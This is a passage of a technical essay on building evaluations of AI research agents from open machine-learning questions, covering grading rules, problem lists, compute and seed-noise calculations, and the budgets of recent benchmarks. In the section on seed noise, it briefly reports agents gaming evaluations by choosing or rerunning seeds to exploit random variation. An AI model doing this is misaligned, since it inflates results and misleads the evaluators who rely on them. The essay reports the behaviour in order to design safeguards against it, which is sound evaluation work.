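| Measured | The penalty, meaning accuracy at predicting the surname when both occurrences of the first name are the same token, minus accuracy when they are not |
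| Yes | The 95% confidence interval for the three-layer penalty divided by the two-layer penalty lies entirely below 0.5 |
| No | The interval lies entirely above 0.5 |
| Undecided | The interval includes 0.5, or the two-layer penalty is under 10 percentage points, whatever the ratio |

Every passage comes in two versions that differ only in how the first occurrence of the name is split. The surnames are random, so a model cannot have learned them from its training text. Because the penalty compares each model with itself, it removes much of the advantage a larger model has on all text. If the two-layer models lose 40 percentage points on average and the three-layer models lose 12, the ratio is 0.3.

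The confidence interval has to account for variation between training runs. With 2,000 passages, a single pair of models would give a narrow interval, even if another pair trained with new seeds gave the opposite answer. Five seeds may be too few, which a pilot run would show.

The answer is "undecided" if the interval includes 0.5 or if the two-layer models hardly suffer from the bug. More seeds might settle the question in the first case but would not help in the second, because there is nothing to fix. The grading should not treat a correct report of either case as a failure. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, so the designer should choose it before anyone runs the experiment. A "no" would then include a real improvement that is smaller than the threshold.

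The bounded version also loses the focus of Nanda's list on how models work, since it tests only whether the third layer helps. A designer could add a second part in which the agent, if the layer does help, identifies which of its components are responsible and tests whether disabling them brings back at least half of the penalty. An agent that receives the whole table also has few decisions left, because it only has to train ten small models and do a calculation. It may be better to give the agent just the question and the meaning of each outcome and let it discover that it needs to control for model size, though graders would then have to accept other sound designs.

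### Mathematics has better lists

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a website of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Each problem has its own page with its history and current status. According to MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, the site listed 1,217 problems on 24 July 2026, with 555 of them marked as solved.

Even a list this well kept needs further selection before it makes a good evaluation. Bloom has criticised using the whole list as a benchmark, because the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort anyone has put into them. Many of those that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. People also tend to announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many problems the systems attempted.

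Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the problem set for *FrontierMath Erdős* in advance. Bloom went through 652 open problems and chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, with no target number and no upper limit on difficulty. A solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. Where an entry was ambiguous, Bloom picked the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Solving one problem was not supposed to lead immediately to a solution of another. The final set contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

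Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A public library already had Lean versions of 50 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom used software to translate the rest, and Bloom checked each translation. An agent succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a usable question. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 of model usage and 72 hours.

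Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures. Of the first five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved three more, but all its attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. By 29 October 2026, about two months after the benchmark's release, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the conjectures, according to Epoch AI. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Models trained later may have these solutions in their training data. Evaluators can therefore drop the solved conjectures and compare all models on the rest, but only because someone keeps a dated record of every solution.

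Machine learning has no equally central and well-maintained list. In AI safety, *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) calls for a regularly updated database that would show the state of research on each subtopic. Such a database would take more work than Bloom's because a finding about one generation of language models may not hold for the next. Its curator would have to revisit answered questions, whereas a proved conjecture stays settled. A careful experiment can also end without a clear result, which doesn't happen when Lean checks a proof.

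### Problems limited by reasoning, compute or measurement

The Scientific Challenge Atlas, the registry for which MICDE wrote its template, is an attempt to do for other sciences what Bloom's list does for mathematics. It was developed with OpenAI and two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and Argonne. MICDE sorts scientific problems into three regimes according to what stands in the way of an answer:

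- In Regime A, the limit is reasoning. The necessary data and theory already exist, but nobody has put them together.
- In Regime B, the limit is compute. A trustworthy computer model of the system exists, and the work lies in searching a huge number of possibilities with it.
- In Regime C, the limit is measurement. The existing data cannot settle the question, or the models are not reliable enough, so somebody has to run new experiments.

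The Atlas accepts only problems limited by reasoning or compute, since an AI system could solve those without waiting for a laboratory.

Machine learning does not fit this scheme neatly. A training run is an experiment that produces new data, but it runs on the computer the agent already has. The question about induction heads therefore belongs with the compute-limited problems, even though it involves no separate model of the system. Hobbhahn's list contains examples of the other two categories. A project that applies better statistics to existing benchmarks mostly needs reasoning and hardly any GPU time. Another project, which would compare evaluation results from before a model's release with the model's behaviour afterwards, needs records of how people use the model, and compute cannot produce those. A designer can sort candidates this way before estimating the resources each one needs,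 and then either drop the measurement-limited ones or supply the missing data.

So far the Atlas is more useful as a set of rules than as a source of questions. In late August 2026, MICDE's *A public registry of machine-reachable scientific problems* listed four problems, all in theoretical physics, and its section on computational science was empty. MICDE hopes to list thousands eventually.

### Weaknesses of lists

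Lists go out of date. In July 2024, Nanda wrote in a note added to the interpretability list that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. For example, the list did not include sparse autoencoders, which separate the concepts inside a network and had since become one of the field's more interesting areas. The list on evaluations contains three questions about whether agents can earn money on their own, and two of them already link to benchmarks that test this. An outdated question may still be open, but that may be because researchers no longer care about the answer.

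People also take the easy problems first. Among the first 90 problems in Bailey's spreadsheet, 10 of the 11 with grade A have finished or ongoing work recorded, compared with only two of the 18 with grade C. This partly reflects the list's audience of beginners. The record also depends on people reporting their own work, so an empty cell does not prove that a problem is open, and some filled cells show only that somebody started, in a few cases as long ago as 2023. Still, a designer who selects the entries without recorded work will get a harder and vaguer set than the original list. Nanda used grade C for problems that were "harder or fuzzier", and the remaining entries include "What's up with few-shot learning?", about how language models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and "Explore Deep Double Descent", about a pattern in how errors change as models grow, with no description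 of what an answer to either would look like.

The author's interests also shape a list. Nanda chose problems that newcomers could easily make progress on, left out many important but less concrete directions, and marked some problems as exciting based on personal taste. Seven of Bloom's 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), which both Erdős and Bloom are fond of. One new insight could conceivably settle all seven. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, and the specific suggestions in Hobbhahn's list begin with scheming and a follow-up to one of Apollo's papers.

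Having more authors helps only to a degree. More than 20 people contributed to Hobbhahn's list, including staff of AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits, according to its announcement, *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, though six were at Apollo. Nearly all of these people work on the subject they are writing about, so they are unlikely to list whether it is worth pursuing as an open question. A designer can draw on several lists by people who disagree with one another, and limit how many questions come from any one list or topic.

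## Estimating how much compute an answer needs

The question about induction heads needs only ten small training runs, so almost any attempt budget would cover it. Another question can look just as modest and cost a thousand times more. A short calculation usually reveals this before anyone has rented a GPU:

compute for an answer = (conditions × seeds × cost per run) + tuning + baselines + failed runs

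The conditions are the versions that an experiment compares, such as two layers and three layers in the induction-head question.

### The cost of one training run

Most language models are transformers, and in a dense transformer every parameter (adjustable number) helps to process every token. Training one takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The time for one run is therefore:

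GPU-hours per run = 6ND ÷ (processor speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Processor speed is the maximum number of operations per second that the manufacturer specifies, and utilisation is the fraction of that maximum that training achieves. An Nvidia H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴.

Suppose the question is whether the order of the training data affects how well a language model predicts new text. The experiment compares four orderings, for example random, short texts first, easy texts first and the most reliable sources last. With five seeds for each, that makes 20 runs:

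| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 125 million | 1.3 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.5 billion | 26 billion |
| Operations per run | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| One run | 1.3 GPU-hours | 141 GPU-hours |
| 20 runs | 26 GPU-hours | 117 GPU-days |

The larger model has about ten times as many parameters and is trained on about ten times as many tokens, so training it takes roughly a hundred times as much compute. Both models get 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. At this ratio, doubling a model's size quadruples the training compute.

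The formula works badly for very small models. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) sets agents seven machine learning tasks on a single Nvidia A100. In one, the starter program trains a four-layer model with roughly three million parameters on 900,000 characters of Shakespeare, five times over. The formula gives a training time of less than a second, but starting the program and loading the data take longer than the arithmetic. Utilisation also varies among larger models, and a program that reaches 20% instead of 40% takes twice as long. It is safer to time a few hundred training steps on the actual processor and scale up to the full run.

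Memory sets a separate limit. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, plus working space that depends on how much text the model processes at once. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needs about 21 gigabytes, not counting working space, and fits on an H100 with 80 gigabytes. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,600 gigabytes and has to be spread over many processors, so a designer with one GPU cannot train it just by waiting longer.

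Elapsed time matters too. One run of the larger model would occupy a single H100 for almost six days. Eight H100s would need about 15 days for all 20 runs, even with no time lost between them. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more processors do not fully make up for less time, because a bigger cluster allows more experiments in each round but not more rounds of learning from the results.

### Tuning, baselines and failed runs

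The 20 runs in the example cover only the final comparison. Each ordering may work best with a different learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Using the best rate for random ordering for every ordering would favour random ordering. Trying five rates for each ordering with one seed takes another 20 runs.

The baseline here is random ordering, which is already one of the four conditions. In other experiments the baseline is a published method that has to be rerun and tuned, which sometimes takes more compute than the new method. Some runs will also crash or contain a mistake. If one run fails for every four that succeed, the 40 runs become 50, and the smaller version takes 65 GPU-hours instead of 26, while the larger version takes 293 GPU-days.

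Putting easy texts first also takes extra compute, because someone has to measure how easy each text is, perhaps by having a trained model predict it. Prediction alone takes 2ND operations, so scoring the whole dataset with a model of the same size would take a third as much compute as a training run. All the seeds can use the same scores.

These estimates depend on the experimental design, and an agent may find one that needs less compute. When Kimi K3 tried SOAP, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters), in a language model, the result was terrible. Kimi K3 reproduced the fault on a small artificial problem, found the cause there and returned to the language model with a repaired version. The repair worked, though SOAP was still worse than the existing optimizer. Searching for the fault with full training runs would have used far more compute.

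### How noise sets the number of seeds

The noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the scores that one condition gets with different seeds. The effect, δ, is the true difference between two conditions. The usual formula for the number of seeds per condition is:

seeds per condition ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, at which two equally good conditions will appear to differ 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The factor of two is there because the averages of both conditions are noisy.

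The next table applies this to the four data orderings, without tuning or failed runs:

| Effect compared with noise | Seeds per ordering | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the noise | 4 | 21 GPU-hours | 94 GPU-days |
| Equal to the noise | 16 | 83 GPU-hours | 376 GPU-days |
| Half the noise | 63 | 328 GPU-hours | 1,479 GPU-days |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as much compute. A designer therefore has to decide what size of difference would matter, because there is no upper limit on the compute needed to answer a question like "does ordering have any effect?"

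The formula underestimates how many seeds are needed when the number is small, because it assumes the noise is known, whereas the experimenter has to estimate it from the same few runs. With four seeds per condition and an effect twice the noise, a standard t-test has a power of about 65%, and it takes six seeds to exceed 80%. When the formula gives 16 seeds, the t-test needs 17, so the error hardly matters.

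A trial with a few seeds gives only a rough estimate of the noise. If five runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.006 and 0.029. At the upper end, the experiment would need about eight times as many seeds as planned.

The number of comparisons also affects how many runs are needed. Four orderings form six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level makes the chance of at least one false alarm much higher than 5%. Dividing the 5% by six is a simple correction, but it raises the multiplier from 15.7 to about 24. Comparing only one ordering with random order avoids the problem and halves the number of runs.

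### Seed noise in the nanoGPT runs

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) gives a sense of how large the noise is. The company ran 153 attempts with 18 AI models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. The trained model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the smaller model above. Agents had to bring its loss, a measure of prediction error, below 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. They started from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps, and the best human entry takes 2,600. The task is verifiable, but an agent working on an open question would face the same noise.

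To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 reduced the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. If the noise is normally distributed, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.0013 across seeds. An experiment with five seeds per condition would then usually detect a loss difference of 0.0026 but miss one of 0.0013.

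Prime Intellect fixed the number of seeds because models in earlier runs had exploited the freedom to choose it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes similar behaviour in InnovationEval, where agents reran near-identical training runs to benefit from random variation. A larger compute budget makes this easier, so a designer should specify how many runs count towards a result.

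The better agents tried an idea with one seed, repeated borderline results with three, and used eight only when the expected gain justified it. If 20 ideas start with one seed, six of them go on to three and two of those go on to eight, the total is 42 runs, compared with 160 if every idea gets eight seeds. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after a single seed, or treated their own programming errors as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique that way.

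Sharing seeds between conditions can also save compute. Even with the same seed, two runs of the same recipe give slightly different losses because GPUs do not perform every calculation in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed can reveal differences that would otherwise take more runs to detect. Prime Intellect deliberately left this technique out of the instructions, and the agents discovered it in 42 of the attempts.

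Kimi K3 rejected a change it had made to the optimizer because the loss was 3.28895 with the change and 3.28684 without it. If the two runs used different seeds, noise alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. If they shared a seed, the evidence for rejecting the change is stronger. The benefit of sharing seeds depends on how similar the conditions being compared are. It may be small when comparing data orderings, because the models see different text from the first step.

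### From one answer to the whole evaluation

An agent will not follow the designer's plan exactly, so the attempt budget should be larger than the estimate. For the smaller data-ordering experiment, which takes 65 GPU-hours with tuning and failures, 100 H100-hours would leave some room for a false start. The designer then multiplies:

evaluation budget = questions × agents × repeats × (compute + model usage + grading)

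With ten questions of this size, five agents and three repeats, there are 150 attempts. The prices below are only illustrative:

| Item | One attempt | 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-hours at $3 an hour | $300 | $45,000 |
| The agent's own model usage | $300 | $45,000 |
| Two expert graders, eight hours each at $100 an hour | $1,600 | $240,000 |
| Total | $2,200 | $330,000 |

Grading makes up almost three-quarters of this total, but the proportions change if the questions concern the larger model. The 20 final runs alone would then cost about $8,450 per attempt, or nearly $1.3 million for all 150.

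The time needed for grading varies widely between evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because experts needed days to review the results. Lee and colleagues used an AI grader, which took 63 hours to assess 135 submissions, or about 28 minutes each. Even when a program calculates the score, some grading work may remain. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check each attempt for cheating and confirmed every accusation by hand. They also paid human experts to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and the experts' attempts cost about 30 times as much as those of Claude Opus 5.5.

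The calculated total is normally an upper limit. Kirgis and colleagues' agents spent only about a third and 40% of their allowances for model usage. The calculation can be exact when agents use all their time. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), three agents made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, and two others made four attempts at each of three tasks. That makes 264 eight-hour attempts, which matches the paper's reported total of about 2,112 GPU-hours. However, this total combines three types of processor that differ considerably in speed.

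Repeats are necessary because an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next. Some papers also call these repeats "seeds", but the variation between attempts is a separate source of noise. At 24 hours, two of Prime Intellect's attempts with the same model and software ended about 54 steps apart. If that is the average gap, the standard deviation is about 48 steps. At the same point, the best attempt by Claude Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps and the best by Opus 5 had reached 3,045. If the models' true averages also differed by 35 steps, detecting the difference reliably would take about 30 attempts with each model. Each attempt uses eight H200s for 24 hours, so comparing the two models on one task would take 11,520 H200-hours.

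This was beyond Prime Intellect's budget. It started at least three attempts for most models and, after about a day, continued the most promising one. Taking the best of three attempts improves the expected result by about 40 steps, so the comparison between models is fair only if every model gets three.

Designers split their attempts between tasks and repeats in different ways. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 tasks, for a total of 756 attempts lasting 2 to 12 hours each. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) had six agents attempt six tasks, once with reference material and once without. None of these 72 attempts was a repeat, so a gap between two agents on a single task could easily be luck. Even with six attempts at each of seven tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate for Opus 5.5 had a wide confidence interval.

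For the same compute, 30 questions with one attempt each usually measure an agent's general ability better than ten questions with three attempts each. Using more questions averages out both the luck of each attempt and the luck of which questions the designer picked. But more questions take more design work, so repeating questions may be the better choice when good ones are scarce.

Some evaluators save money by using fewer questions. MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions, allows 24 hours for each. Its designers recommend a subset of 22 when the full set needs too many resources, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used that subset. One pass then takes at most 528 hours instead of 1,800.

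### Attempt budgets in recent evaluations

Recent budgets per attempt differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The table includes *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), which turns recent papers into tasks for a single GPU. Prime Intellect reports the budget for NanoGPT-Bench, a related speedrun test by the company Intology that is also in the table.

| Evaluation | Processors | Time limit | GPU-hours per attempt |
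|---|---|---|---|
| 1GC-7RC, Kampa and colleagues | One A100 | 40 minutes to 2 hours | Up to 2 |
| *Can LLM Agents Discover?* | One A40, L40S or V100 | 8 hours | 8 |
| *When AI Designs AI* | One V100 | 24 hours | Up to 24 |
| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | One GPU | 12 to 24 hours | Up to 24 |
| TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn | One H100 | 120 hours | Up to 40 of active use |
| NanoGPT-Bench, as given by Prime Intellect | Eight H100s | About 2.7 days | About 520 |
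| nanoGPT runs, Prime Intellect | Eight H200s | None fixed, up to about 8 days in practice | About 1,540 |
| InnovationEval, Owen and Bye | – | – | 3,000 |

Nearly all of these evaluations use verifiable tasks, but an open question would have to fit within similar budgets. At 40% utilisation, an A100 would need about four hours for one run of the smaller data-ordering model, so even the longest task in 1GC-7RC would reach its time limit halfway through the run. A V100 could finish two runs of that model in 24 hours, and an H100 could finish the 20 final runs and about ten more for tuning in 40 hours. If InnovationEval's processors were as fast as H100s, its 3,000 GPU-hours would cover the 20 runs of the larger model but leave almost nothing for tuning or mistakes.

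A small budget still allows useful comparisons if the designer chooses tasks that fit it. The seven tasks in 1GC-7RC take seven hours in total, so Kampa and colleagues could test seven agents five times each in at most 245 A100-hours, less than one average attempt at NanoGPT-Bench would use. Agents must train every model from scratch, except in the task of labelling each pixel in a photograph. For that task, the researchers supplied two partly trained models, because training a competitive one from scratch would take longer than the 80 minutes allowed.

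Some evaluators set a limit in dollars instead. According to Prime Intellect, METR gave six agents up to five days and $10,000 each, including GPU costs, for another version of the speedrun. Under such a limit, an agent can choose between thinking longer and running more experiments. But the result depends on GPU and model prices at the time, which makes it harder to compare with later evaluations.

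### When training is not the main cost

Many questions are about existing models, so the compute goes to inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose we ask how much a seven-billion-parameter model gains from answering a problem 64 times and choosing the most common answer. With 1,000 problems and 2,000 tokens per answer, the model produces 128 million tokens. This takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, about as many as one training run of the smaller data-ordering model. However, generating text often leaves most of a processor's capacity idle while it waits for data from memory. At a tenth of the training speed, the experiment would take about 12 GPU-hours.

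Providers of commercial models charge for usage. At $10 per million tokens, the same experiment costs $1,280. Kirgis and colleagues' allowance had to cover both the agent's own thinking and any experiments on the provider's models. An agent that thinks more then has less to spend on experiments, so a designer may prefer to budget for the two separately.

Experiments on human judgment need human raters. If two groups each compare a different chatbot with the same rival, and users prefer one chatbot to the rival 60% of the time and the other 50%, detecting the difference takes about 390 people per group. This comes from the seed formula, 15.7 × (0.5/0.1)², where 0.5 is the approximate standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer. At $5 a person, one experiment costs about $3,900, and 150 attempts would cost nearly $600,000. The designer can collect judgments in advance for all agents to share,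 but only if the designer knows which ones they will need. An agent that then thinks of a better comparison cannot test it.

The designer usually has to arrange data access only once. The 26 billion tokens for the larger model are easy to store, since they take up only about 52 gigabytes at two bytes per token. Permission to use medical records or a company's user logs can take months to get and may not extend to an AI agent. Agents without internet access also need every dataset in place before they start, so the designer has to choose the datasets in advance, and the agent can tell from that choice where to look for an answer.

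## Fitting a question to the budget and testing the fit

Training one language model with 100 billion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, takes about 830,000 H100-hours, so no agent can find out by experiment which mix of code and prose produces the best model of that size. A designer who wants to keep the question has to shrink it, and every way of shrinking it leaves part of the original question unanswered.

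A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Fine-tuning is a much shorter stage of further training.

| Change | Cheaper question | What the answer no longer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Which of four mixes is best for a model with 125 million parameters? | Whether the same mix is best at 100 billion |
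| Less data | Which mix is best after a tenth of the usual training text? | Whether the order changes later in training |
| Released checkpoints | Do existing models that saw more code score higher on reasoning tests? | Whether the code caused the difference |
| Fine-tuning instead of pretraining | Does further training on code improve an existing model's reasoning? | What code does when a model sees it from the start |
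| Narrower claim | At one size, does 30% code beat 10% on two named tests? | Anything about other mixes, sizes or tests |

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that every such saving relies on an assumption that may be false. An experiment on a small model can show cause and effect only for small models. Comparing released models can cover models of the size in question, but it leaves the cause uncertain. A study that combines several shortcuts relies on the assumptions of all of them.

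### When small-model findings hold

Experiments on small models have misled researchers before. An influential 2020 study concluded that, as compute grows, a model's parameter count should grow much faster than its training data, so developers trained several large models on too little text. In 2022, another team found that the two should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters.

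They argue that when small-scale findings fail to hold for larger models, the usual reason is that the small models weren't tuned well enough. They trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and tested whether the loss of the smaller ones predicts the loss of the larger ones. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no usable pattern. They found a rough pattern with 64 combinations and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are harder to tune because good settings are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

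Shrinking the model therefore saves less than the compute formula suggests. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, but 256 such runs could take up to 256 GPU-hours. If an agent tries only four settings on a tiny model before naming the better method, its result may only show which method had luckier settings.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, should come before or after each processing step. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie and colleagues trained about 1,500 models of three sizes, none above 134 million parameters, using roughly as much compute as five runs of a one-billion-parameter model. "Before" was easier to tune and did better across the sizes they tested. Beyond those sizes, the result depended on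 whether both designs were assumed to approach the same minimum loss, in which case "before" stays ahead, or each its own, in which case "after" eventually wins. They weighed this evidence knowing the accepted answer, which an agent working on an open question would not have. A question designer can avoid the need to extrapolate by asking which placement is better between 4 million and 134 million parameters.

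Questions about training data are harder to scale down to a small budget. Lourie and colleagues use loss as a proxy for ability, which works only if the models being compared were trained on the same data. A model trained on more code predicts code better and may predict prose worse, so which data mix gives the lowest loss depends on the test text.

How well small training runs predict the best data for larger models depends on the training settings and the test. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) used 512 mixes at a scale of one million parameters to predict how mixes would rank at one billion. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation, was 0.975. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, found a correlation below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above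 0.92 when they used much lower ones. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 datasets and 14 model sizes up to one billion parameters. It found that predicting the best dataset from small runs took much less compute for the exam-style tests MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Prediction was difficult at every size for SocialIQA, a test about social situations.

These figures come from different datasets and measures, so they do not show which approach is most reliable. They suggest that small models can sort good data from bad but are less useful for choosing between data of similar quality. Even *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* predicted the wrong order for about one in 16 pairs of mixes. One billion parameters is also only a hundredth of the model size in the original question.

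Predictions sometimes hold over larger gaps. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite conclusions about data selection that flipped when other training settings changed. Some abilities appear only above a certain model size, so researchers can't study them in smaller models. Somebody has to run a larger experiment to find out whether small-scale results transfer.

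If an experiment is too large for each attempt to run, the designer could run it once and share the result. For example, each agent could study two data orderings in small models and predict which will do better at 1.3 billion parameters. Training one model on each ordering takes about 280 H100-hours in total, or less than two per attempt if 150 attempts share the result. Running several seeds would take more compute but still fit the budget. The question would then have a known answer to grade against. However, an agent that guesses will be right half the time, so graders would still need to read the reasoning.

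### Other ways to shrink a question

Training the same model on less data reduces compute in proportion to the data, which saves less than shrinking the model and the data together. A problem that matters in a long run may also not show up in a short one. For example, if there is little good code to train on, a full run has to repeat it many times, while a short run may never repeat it.

Researchers who use released checkpoints don't have to train their own models, but the released models usually differ in several ways at once. König and colleagues give the example of newer model families, which reach a given benchmark score with less compute. Their architectures have improved, but their developers have also chosen training data that look more like the benchmarks, and it is hard to separate these two effects by comparing released models.

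Some model families avoid this problem because their developers deliberately varied one thing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses Pythia, a family of language models with the same architecture and training data. It ranks seven benchmarks by a measure of the models' internal representations. The ranking was identical at 160 million and 410 million parameters and almost the same at 2.8 billion. For questions about data, an agent could use the more than 30,000 checkpoints from *DataDecide*, whose developers varied the training data. This would require only inference, but the agent could only answer questions about datasets that the developers included.

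Fine-tuning changes what the experiment measures, even if the model is the right size. Researchers who study whether models leak private data often fine-tune a model on the same private examples several times. In pretraining, a model usually sees each text once and forgets much of what it saw early on. According to König and colleagues, the fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overestimate leakage, and developers who rely on them may give up performance for protection they don't need.

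One training run can sometimes combine many experiments. To study memorisation, an agent can randomly choose which documents to put in the training data, then compare how well the model predicts the included and excluded documents. This avoids a separate run for each document. But all the documents affect the same parameters, so including one may change how the model handles another.

A narrower claim is the safest option because it needs no assumption about other model sizes or datasets, but few people may care about the answer. The question about induction heads is narrow in this way. Whatever the designer gives up, the question should include its limits, for example "in models of up to 134 million parameters", and the grading should penalise an agent that claims more.

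### Screens for tractability

Screening for tractability often starts with trying to run the code. For *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) built 48 tasks in which an agent has to improve on a machine learning paper's published result. They started with Papers With Code, a site that links papers to their code and data. Automatic filters kept papers from after January 2024 that had public materials and a well-defined metric, which left about 380.

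Workers then spent 15 to 20 minutes on each repository, following its instructions to install the software, locate the data and try to start training on a single GPU. They discarded a repository if a component was missing, the data were inaccessible, training did not start, or they estimated that the full training would take more than 24 hours. About seven in eight candidates failed. Moukpe and colleagues do not report how many failed for each reason, so the share that needed too much compute is unknown. Broken installations may have removed many questions that would have fit the compute budget.

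The workers also accepted tasks that needed up to 24 hours of training, but agents had only 6 or 12 hours per attempt on an H100, so a task could pass the screen even if an agent didn't have time to train the original model once. A designer should set the screen's limit well below the attempt budget, since an experiment needs several runs.

Garikaparthi and colleagues screened more thoroughly for ResearchGym, starting with 1,387 papers that had received distinctions at four 2025 conferences. A language model extracted details such as the memory each paper's experiments needed, and the team checked 100 of these extractions by hand. Filters then removed surveys, theory papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. This left 90 papers, and the team chose five of them by hand. The five papers contain 39 sub-tasks, most of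 which test a method on a different dataset or in a different setting. Each task runs on one GPU for up to 24 hours.

Not all of the last 85 papers were too expensive. The team wanted a small, varied set, and also dropped papers whose method had improved on earlier ones by only a point or two. But the manual check did find costs that the automatic one had missed:

- Some papers did not mention their GPUs but needed more than 48 gigabytes of memory.
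- Others fitted on a small GPU but took days to train.
- One used datasets of more than 300 gigabytes that required permission to download.
- One measured speed and memory use on a particular small device, so its baselines would have meant nothing on another processor.

The team then removed each paper's method from its code, leaving the data, baselines and scoring program for the agent. To test this setup, they put each method back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations, which shows that at least one good solution fits it.

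Both benchmarks use published papers with fixed metrics, so only some of these checks work for open questions. A designer can still test whether the software runs, the data are available, the model fits in memory and the baseline finishes in time. But the designer can't restore a published method, because an open question has none. Answering the question may also require experiments that nobody has written code for, and it is hard to estimate from a working baseline how long those would take.

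### Checking a plan against a budget

A designer can also check resource needs before anyone writes code. *AlphaIdeaBench* does this with research proposals. Its 100 tasks, half from workshop calls and half from surveys, all come with the "academic" budget below. The agent sees the limits and must include a resource plan in its proposal.

| Budget | A100 GPU-hours | Model usage | Calendar time | Human annotation |
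|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 20 on one GPU | $20 | 2 weeks | 8 hours |
| Academic | 200 on four GPUs | $200 | 8 weeks | 40 hours |
| Lab | 2,000 on eight GPUs | $2,000 | 16 weeks | 80 hours |

A language model scores each proposal's budget feasibility from 1 to 5. A proposal gets 1 if it clearly exceeds the budget, 3 if only a scaled-down trial would fit, and 5 if there is ample room for baselines, repeated runs and tests that remove one component at a time. Designers could apply the same scale to candidate questions. The distinction between 3 and 5 is especially useful because a question can seem to fit the budget when only a demonstration would.

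Eight idea-generating systems built on the same model had average feasibility scores between 4.27 and 4.88. These high scores are weak evidence that the plans would work, since nobody ran the experiments or compared the scores with human judgments. The judge did give some plans low scores, including a 2 for a proposal to design proteins based on many possible shapes of a molecule, because preparing the data and calibrating the method would take more than 200 GPU-hours.

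In a separate study, *AlphaIdeaBench* varied the budget and kept the topic, system and judge the same. For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, the student budget led to a simulated tabletop experiment, and the lab budget led to simulation plus 240 trials with a real robot. As the budget grew, the interpretability plans went from analysing existing sparse autoencoders to training new ones on a two-billion-parameter model, and then to studying the reasoning of models with eight or nine billion parameters. For software tool use, which needs little compute, a larger budget only added tests. The lab plan for that topic used 740 of the 2,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1,400 for robots and 1,850 for interpretability.

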